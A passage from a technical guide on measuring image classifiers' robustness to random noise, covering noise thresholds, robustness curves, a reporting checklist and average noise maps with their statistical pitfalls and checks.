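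The method assumes that the reason for censoring is unrelated to the outcome, as *Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis* (2020) points out. A tester who saves model calls by stopping early on images that seem especially robust breaks this assumption and gets an estimate that is too low. Using the same upper limit for every image avoids the problem.

### Curves of unflipped images

Plotting the share of images still unflipped at each noise level, in the same way as the earlier accuracy curve, avoids having to invent a value for censored images. Suppose model C has the thresholds from the first example above (0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and above 1), and model D has thresholds of 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.18 on the same images.

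| Noise level σ | Unflipped for C | Unflipped for D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.16 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.18 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 0% |

The medians, 0.15 and 0.16, are almost the same, so they don't show the crossing at about σ = 0.16. If C's last image belongs to the favoured class, C's advantage in strong noise may have little to do with recognising the object.

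*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed similar curves for deliberately chosen perturbations, and Risse and colleagues showed that the curves of real models can cross. On CIFAR-10, they compared four training methods meant to improve robustness. When each pixel value could change by up to 1/255, adversarial training had the lowest error rate of the four, 38%. At 8/255 it had the highest, 92%, while another method's error rate rose only from 43% to 73%.

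They also proved that the better classifier can change any number of times as the perturbation size increases. For any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, one can find data and two classifiers where one classifier does better at every size on the first list and the other does better at every size on the second. Testing a few sizes therefore cannot establish which classifier is better at the sizes in between. They examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them reported results for only one size.

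### A comparison between datasets

In June 2026, Levene and Harris proposed a way to compare robustness to Gaussian noise across datasets. Their *black-box* method needs only a network's inputs and outputs. It measures the average error over a whole test set, not the flips of individual images, so it does not give noise thresholds.

Their measure is the smallest error bound θ that holds with a chosen probability:

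ρ(σ) = the smallest θ for which P(error at noise level σ ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, the average error stays at or below ρ(σ) in 95% of noise draws. For classifiers, the error is the *Brier score*, based on the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. It runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one.

A robustness curve in their sense shows ρ(σ) divided by the error without noise, at levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They fit each curve with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used to describe growth:

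f(σ) = d + (A − d) · exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

Here d and A are the lower and upper limits, b sets the steepness, and c is the noise level at which the curve rises fastest. The curve fit the data very closely on all five datasets. On MNIST, the error rose fastest at σ = 0.40 and levelled off at about 31 times its value without noise.

MNIST was the only image dataset, and Levene and Harris used 1,000 of its test images. The breast cancer data consist of measurements taken from images of cells, and the other three datasets are unrelated to images. To rank the datasets, they rescaled every fitted curve to run from 0 to 1 and calculated over how much of the noise range each curve lay below the others. A higher index means greater robustness. The table compares this index with the noise level at which the error bound reaches twice the error without noise.

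| Dataset | Size | Robustness index | σ at which the bound doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths | 31 years | 0.99 | 0.055 |
| Flu vaccination | 31 countries | 0.66 | 0.073 |
| Breast cancer | 569 cases | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Heart disease | 237 cases | 0.28 | above 1 |
| MNIST | 1,000 test images | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The two measures rank the networks in nearly opposite orders. The network for cancer deaths has the highest index, but its error doubles at a lower noise level than any other network's. Its fitted curve rises to 242 times the error without noise, so even a large increase in error is a small part of the full rise. Rescaling the curve hides such an increase, and the index mainly shows whether a curve rises early or late relative to its own maximum.

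Dividing by the error without noise causes a further problem for classifiers. A network that gives all labels equal probability has a Brier score of 0.45 with ten labels and 0.25 with two. The first score is 33 times what the MNIST network gets without noise, while the second is only 2.4 times what the heart disease network gets. The fitted upper limits are close to these ratios, at 31 and 2.2. The height of each curve therefore depends largely on the number of labels and on how well the network performs without noise.

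Levene and Harris multiply σ by the standard deviation of each input feature, so their σ values are not on the usual pixel scale. A pixel that is black in every image, for example, gets no noise. They also use a different network for each dataset, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of the data and the network.

### Reporting checklist

A report on noise thresholds should give:

- the dataset, the number of images and how the tester chose them;
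- each model's accuracy on clean images, and its thresholds on images that all the models classify correctly;
- the image size at which the tester added the noise, the resizing tool and method, and the normalization constants;
- the noise family, the level on the scale from 0 to 1 and the RMS change after clipping;
- the set of labels, the required flip share q, the number of draws and the grid of levels;
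- the highest level tested and the share of images that never flipped;
- the median threshold and the curve of unflipped images;
- the label that each model gives to pure noise, with separate results for images that already have it.

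## What does an average of the noise patterns show?

The average of the noise patterns that flip an image's label shows which pixels affect the classifier's decision near that image, and whether brightening or darkening each one moves the image towards the decision boundary. If the classifier is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the average points straight at the boundary. For a neural network, the average is only a rough guide, because it can miss features the network relies on and can contain a faint copy of the original image that has nothing to do with the network.

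To make an *average noise map*, a tester adds many random noise patterns of the same level to one image, one at a time, and sorts them by whether they flipped the label. The tester then averages each group pixel by pixel and subtracts the non-flipping average from the flipping one. A positive value in the map means that brightening that pixel makes a flip more likely, while a negative value means that darkening it does.

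For the two-pixel image with values 0.8 and 0.5 and Gaussian noise at σ = 0.2, the flipping patterns average −0.22 on each pixel and the others average +0.04, so the map is −0.26 on each. The values are equal because the classifier gives both pixels equal weight.

### From human vision to image classifiers

The method comes from research on human hearing and vision. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, traces it to 1965, when a graduate student set out to record the noise in a tone-detection experiment and relate it to the listeners' answers. The first visual maps followed in 1996. An observer looked at two lines side by side and judged, 1,600 times, whether the right one was level with the left or a pixel higher. The left line never moved, so an ideal observer would have used only the right one, but the map showed that this observer used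 both. Ahumada attributes this to the observer being unsure of the lines' exact position and so having to compare them.

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the method to image classifiers. For a classifier with two classes, their map is

c = (n̄₁₂ + n̄₂₂) − (n̄₁₁ + n̄₂₁),

where n̄ₛᵣ is the average noise over all trials in which the image belonged to class s and the classifier answered r. If class 1 is the digit 1 and class 2 is the digit 7, n̄₁₂ is the average noise that made the network call a 1 a 7. With only one clean image, correctly labelled as class 1, the formula reduces to n̄₁₂ − n̄₁₁, the flipping average minus the non-flipping average.

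### The linear case

For a linear classifier, a flip occurs when the noise's component towards the boundary, s, exceeds the boundary distance δ. The rest of the noise is independent of s, so it averages to zero among the flipping patterns as it does among all patterns. The average flipping pattern therefore points straight at the boundary, and its length is the mean of s over the draws in which s exceeds δ:

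m = σφ(δ/σ) / Φ(−δ/σ).

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−δ/σ) is the flip probability. Ahumada derives the same result by rotating the noise so that one axis lies along the classifier's weights.

When σ = δ, φ(1) is 0.242 and Φ(−1) is 0.159, so m is about 1.5σ. The patterns that leave the label unchanged average 0.29σ in the opposite direction. Their average is shorter because there are more of them and the two groups together must average to zero. This explains why averages from wrong answers looked clearer than averages from right ones, as Ahumada had noticed in the early maps. Wrong answers were rarer, so each carried more information.

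People sometimes give different answers to the same noisy picture, and Ahumada's calculation shows that this inconsistency shrinks the average. A network that always gives the same label to the same input does not have this problem.

### How many flips a map needs

The remainders cancel only gradually. After n flips, each pixel of the flipping average still has a random error of about σ/√n, and the error over the whole image has length about σ√(D/n). On an MNIST digit with σ = δ, this length falls to 1.5σ, the length of the useful part of the average, after about 340 flips. The correlation between the average and the true direction to the boundary is then 0.71.

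The table gives figures calculated from the flipping patterns alone, for a flat boundary, unclipped noise and σ = δ. Subtracting the non-flipping patterns reduces the number of draws needed by about a sixth.

| Image | Flips for a correlation of 0.71 | Draws needed to get them | Flips for a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 340 | 2,100 | 1,400 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 1,300 | 8,300 | 5,600 |
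| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 | 65,000 | 410,000 | 276,000 |

An ordinary threshold measurement produces too few flips for a reliable average. At the threshold for q = 1.5%, 1,000 draws contain about 15 flips. On an MNIST digit, the average of those 15 noise patterns has a useful part of 2.5σ and a random part of 7.2σ, so its correlation with the useful part is only 0.33.

Experiments on people also require many trials. Duwell and Greenberg (2026), in *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments*, write that they usually need 5,000 to 10,000, and propose specially designed noise to reduce that number. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, early studies with pure noise took thousands of trials per person, and adding the noise to a blurred base image reduced this to several hundred.

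A tester who can see inside a network can find the local direction to the boundary with less computation, because the gradient of the network's scores gives it in one backward pass. Average noise maps are most useful for classifiers that return only labels, such as those behind many online services.

### Averages around one image and averages of pure noise

A linear classifier has the same weights everywhere, so maps made around different images all point the same way. In a neural network, the direction to the boundary changes from place to place, so an average taken around one image estimates the direction near that image. A tester can also classify pure noise, with no image underneath, and average the patterns that received each label. Those averages show the broad arrangements of light and dark that generally favour each label.

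*Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) argues for using pure noise because a map made around real images depends on which images the researcher chose. That is a good reason to use pure noise to study overall leanings, but it doesn't apply to noise thresholds, since each threshold is specific to one image.

In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) made maps around a single face midway between the average male and the average female face. They added 20,000 noise patterns to the face for each network, and 16 people classified 1,000 noisy faces each. The map for VGG-Face, a network first trained to identify individuals, correlated with the human map at 0.73. The map for AlexNet, first trained to recognise objects, correlated at −0.04, although AlexNet classified 89.3% of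 test faces correctly.

Agreement between VGG-Face and people was strong for coarse patterns (0.87) and weak for the finest ones (0.11). Leftover randomness may explain part of that drop, since the finest patterns had about 3,000 values to estimate and the coarsest had only 12.

Song and colleagues also used each map as a simple classifier on 26,902 other faces. The scores of male and female faces differed by 1.62 standard deviations with VGG-Face's map and by 1.58 with the human map. With AlexNet's map, the difference was 0.35 in the wrong direction, about as large as the 0.30 from a map with scrambled pixels. Song and colleagues conclude that AlexNet used completely different information from people. AlexNet's response to faces may instead have been too far from linear for any average to capture, and the published comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

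### A million noise images

Borji and Lin gave a million images of pure noise to a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly. They then averaged the noise images that received each label. The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. The network labelled most of the noise "8", and Borji and Lin suggest that an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits. When they gave the averages to the network, it labelled each one as the matching digit, except the average for 8, which it labelled "2".

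Borji and Lin made the same maps for logistic regression, a linear classifier that was right on 92.46% of test digits. These maps did not look like digits. They then measured how much information each set of maps contained by using the maps as a classifier. They gave each test image the label of the map with which it had the largest *dot product*, the sum of the products of corresponding pixel values. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. For comparison, they also classified the test images using the average training image of each class in place of the maps.

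| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy of the noise maps | Accuracy of the average training images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 25.8% | 63.1% |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 47.6% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 23.7% | 28.7% |

The maps that looked like digits were much worse at classifying digits than the maps that did not. The CIFAR-10 maps did not resemble their classes either, but their accuracy was more than twice chance. A map's appearance is therefore not a reliable guide to how much information it carries, so a tester has to measure that information separately.

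Borji and Lin suggest that the recognisable maps may mean convolutional networks extract features as human vision does, but the accuracy figures give little support to this. Logistic regression is linear apart from the final choice between labels, so the theory gives good reason to trust its maps. Those maps look like nothing in particular, so what separates a 3 from the other nine digits does not have to resemble a 3.

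Even for logistic regression, the maps lost much of what the classifier had learned. The classifier's actual weights, used in the same way, classified 83.8% of the digits correctly. One possible reason for the loss is that a rare label tends to have a longer average pattern, as in the linear calculation, and a dot product favours longer maps.

The number of patterns averaged into each map can vary enormously. Borji and Lin published the counts for a million noise images on Fashion-MNIST, using the smoother noise described below. The network labelled 484,047 of them "bag", 203 "sneaker" and 3 "sandal". The random error in the sandal map is therefore about 400 times as large as in the bag map. Two other types of network trained on MNIST labelled no noise images "1", so that label had no map.

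On ImageNet the method barely worked. The best maps, from ResNet-152, classified 0.18% of 50,000 photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% by chance. Of the 1,000 labels, 564 were never given to a noise image. GoogLeNet gave every noise image the same label, so there was no second map to compare. The poor results may be due more to the test than to the networks, because the noise images were 32 by 32 pixels and the networks had learned from photographs of 224 by 224.

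Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, studied networks trained on images in which noise had replaced most of the pixels. Their theory predicts that such a network gives an image the label of the class whose average training image it most resembles. In their experiments, this rule was as accurate as the networks when noise replaced about 90% of the pixels in training. The theory doesn't explain the digit-like maps of Borji and Lin, whose network learned from clean digits. But networks trained on heavily corrupted images would be a good test of the averaging method, because the researcher would know in advance that the maps should look like the classes.

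### Noise that already contains structure

Borji and Lin also tried smoother noise, closer to real pictures, to reduce the number of images needed. They built it from random combinations of wave patterns, with strengths taken from the training images. The new maps looked more like the classes on all three small datasets. The maps' accuracy rose from 25.8% to 35.5% on MNIST but fell from 23.7% to 21.7% on CIFAR-10.

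Some of the extra likeness probably comes from the noise. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025), in *Structure from Noise*, calculate what happens when neighbouring values of Gaussian noise vary together. If a selection rule compares each pattern with a template w, the average of the selected patterns points along

Σw,

where Σ is the table of covariances between the noise values. The average is thus the template after the noise's own correlations have reshaped it. If the noise is smooth, the map is smooth too, even when the classifier's weights are not.

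In the extreme case, Borji and Lin generated noise with two small networks briefly trained on MNIST. Averaging about 100 patterns was then enough to produce digit-like maps, but the patterns already contained faint digits. Any classifier that recognised those digits would produce similar maps, so the maps' likeness to digits is weak evidence about the classifier being tested.

Balanov and colleagues treat the averaging effect as an error to avoid. In electron microscopy, researchers search very noisy pictures for copies of a molecule by selecting the patches that best match a template. Balanov and colleagues ran this procedure on pure noise, and the average of the selected patches still closely resembled the template. Testers who make a noise map use the same effect deliberately, with the classifier in place of the template. The map is therefore trustworthy only if the classifier alone selects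 the patterns. If the tester also discards patterns that look wrong, or aligns them before averaging, the map also reflects the tester's expectations.

### Mixing digits with noise

Borji and Lin also mixed MNIST digits with noise and plotted accuracy against the digit's share of the mixture. The curve was S-shaped, rising from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean digits. It resembles a *psychometric curve*, which shows how often a person recognises a signal as it gets stronger.

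For a single image that the classifier labels correctly without noise, the threshold for q = 10% is the noise level at which such a curve first falls to 90%. The published curves combine many images of each digit, so they do not give thresholds for individual images. The horizontal scale also needs converting, because the digit fades as the noise grows. If the digit's share of the mixture is γ, the noise relative to the digit's contrast is proportional to (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1 for an even mixture and 4 when γ = 1/5.

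The researchers then changed constants inside the network. Raising those in the fully connected layer near the output made every digit easier to recognise at a given amount of noise. The same kind of change in the second convolutional layer helped with the digit 3 but made 0 and 1 harder to recognise. A classifier can thus become more robust for one label by outputting that label more often, without any improvement in the features it detects.

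They also mixed the maps into other images. The network assigned the map's label to 20.7% of even mixtures of a map and pure noise, but to only 10.2% of even mixtures of a map and a real digit, hardly more than the 10% expected by chance. When the map made up 80% of the mixture, the shares rose to 66.6% for noise and 21.4% for real digits. Maps made from pure noise therefore influenced the labels of real digits much less than those of noise, as one would expect if the maps describe the network's behaviour far from real images.

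Overall leanings can still reveal problems that tests on ordinary images miss. In another experiment, Borji and Lin put a small cross in the top left corner of half of the training 0s and labelled those images "1". The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly but classified every 0 that had a cross as a 1. Its noise maps had a strong spot where the cross had been. A threshold test on clean digits would probably have missed the problem, because random noise rarely forms a cross.

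### Traces of the original image

Salt-and-pepper noise pulls pixel values towards grey on average, so a map made by averaging this noise around an image contains a faint negative of the image. The negative would appear even if the classifier ignored the image and chose its labels at random. On a typical MNIST digit at p = 0.1, the negative is as strong as the randomness left in the average after about 20 draws.

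Subtracting the average of the non-flipping patterns removes this negative, but the outline of the image may remain. For a linear classifier that uses many pixels, each value in the map is roughly the pixel's weight times the noise variance at that pixel. At p = 0.1, the variance on a black or white pixel is 1.9 times that on a mid-grey one. Dividing each value by the variance at its pixel corrects for this.

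Clipping leaves a similar negative of the image, because on average it brightens black pixels and darkens white ones. A tester can avoid this by averaging the unclipped noise, but black and white pixels then appear at about half their true weight, because half of the draws have no effect on them. If the tester instead averages the clipped changes and subtracts the average from draws that did not flip the classification, these pixels appear at about a third of their true weight.

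*Reverse correlation of natural statistics for ecologically relevant characterization* (2025) states that a map directly shows what an observer looks for if the observer compares each picture with a template and the noise is equally likely to point in any direction, as Gaussian noise is. If either condition fails, the map can be too distorted to interpret. Salt-and-pepper, uniform and clipped Gaussian noise all fail the second condition.

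The same study compared five ways of correcting such maps in experiments with people. Logistic regression, which fits weights that predict the answers from the noise, was among the best. A tester could use it to predict flips from the noise, although the study also found plausible situations in which it gives misleading results.

### Features that cancel out

Some features affect a classifier whether they are lighter or darker than their surroundings. A network that detects an edge in either form responds equally to a noise pattern and its negative, so the two cancel in the average. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) shows this with 120,000 simulated noise patterns. The average had a correlation of 0.990 with the true feature for a unit that responded to one form of it, but 0.061 for a unit that was just as selective and responded equally to both forms.

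In the simulation, comparing variances instead of averages recovered the missing feature. Suppose an image has two flat boundaries at equal distances δ on opposite sides. The flipping patterns average to zero, but at σ = δ their variance in the direction perpendicular to the boundaries is 2.5 times that of the noise in general. A search for the direction with the most unusual variance finds this direction, and in the simulation the result had a correlation of 0.989 with the true feature. If the two boundaries lead to different labels, a simpler remedy is to make a separate map for each new label.

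Features that can appear in several places cancel in a similar way. Ahumada describes an observer who looked for fine stripes in noise across 8,000 trials. The trials with stripes produced a map that resembled the stripes, but the trials without stripes produced no visible map. He considers this consistent with the observer being unsure where the light and dark bands would fall. Convolutional networks often respond to a feature in many positions, so an empty map is not evidence that a network ignores the feature.

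### Mixed images, mixed levels and rescaled pictures

Averaging over different images blurs the map if their boundaries lie in different directions. For example, if 100 images have boundary directions at right angles to one another, the average direction has a correlation of only 0.1 with the direction for any one image.

If the classifier is linear, mixing noise levels doesn't change the direction of the average. In a network, faint noise may flip a 4 to "9" while strong noise flips it to "8", the label the network gives most noise. A map that combines both levels describes neither change. Patterns saved from a sweep have this problem because they come from many levels.

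An average is also very different from a typical flipping pattern. At σ = δ on an MNIST digit, the average has a useful length of 1.5σ, while each pattern averaged is about 28σ long. The correlation between a single flipping pattern and the direction to the boundary is therefore only about 0.05, and the pattern looks like any other noise. Software that displays a map usually stretches its values to fill the range from black to white, which makes a tiny average difference look like a bold shape.

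### Checking a map

A tester can measure the random error by splitting the draws in half, making a map from each half, and correlating the two maps. In the linear example on MNIST, two maps from 340 flips each would have a correlation of about 0.5. This test does not detect a trace of the original image, because the trace would appear in both maps and raise the correlation.

Shuffling the answers detects such a trace. The tester keeps the noise patterns and the number of flips but assigns the flips to patterns at random, then recomputes the map. Any shape that remains comes from the procedure. For example, the plain average of salt-and-pepper patterns still shows a negative of the image after shuffling. Scrambling the pixels of a finished map, as Song and colleagues did, is a weaker control for this purpose because it also destroys the trace.

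Shuffled maps also show how large a value can get by chance. At the common 5% significance level, about 39 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST map would appear significant even if the classifier's answers were unrelated to the noise.

The most direct way to check the map is to add it to the clean image and scale it up until the label flips. On a linear classifier, a map with a correlation of 0.71 flips the label at a length of 1.4δ. A map with scrambled pixels would typically need a length of tens of times δ, if it flipped the label at all. For a network, the length that flips the label is an upper limit on the image's boundary distance, even if the map has no recognizable pattern.
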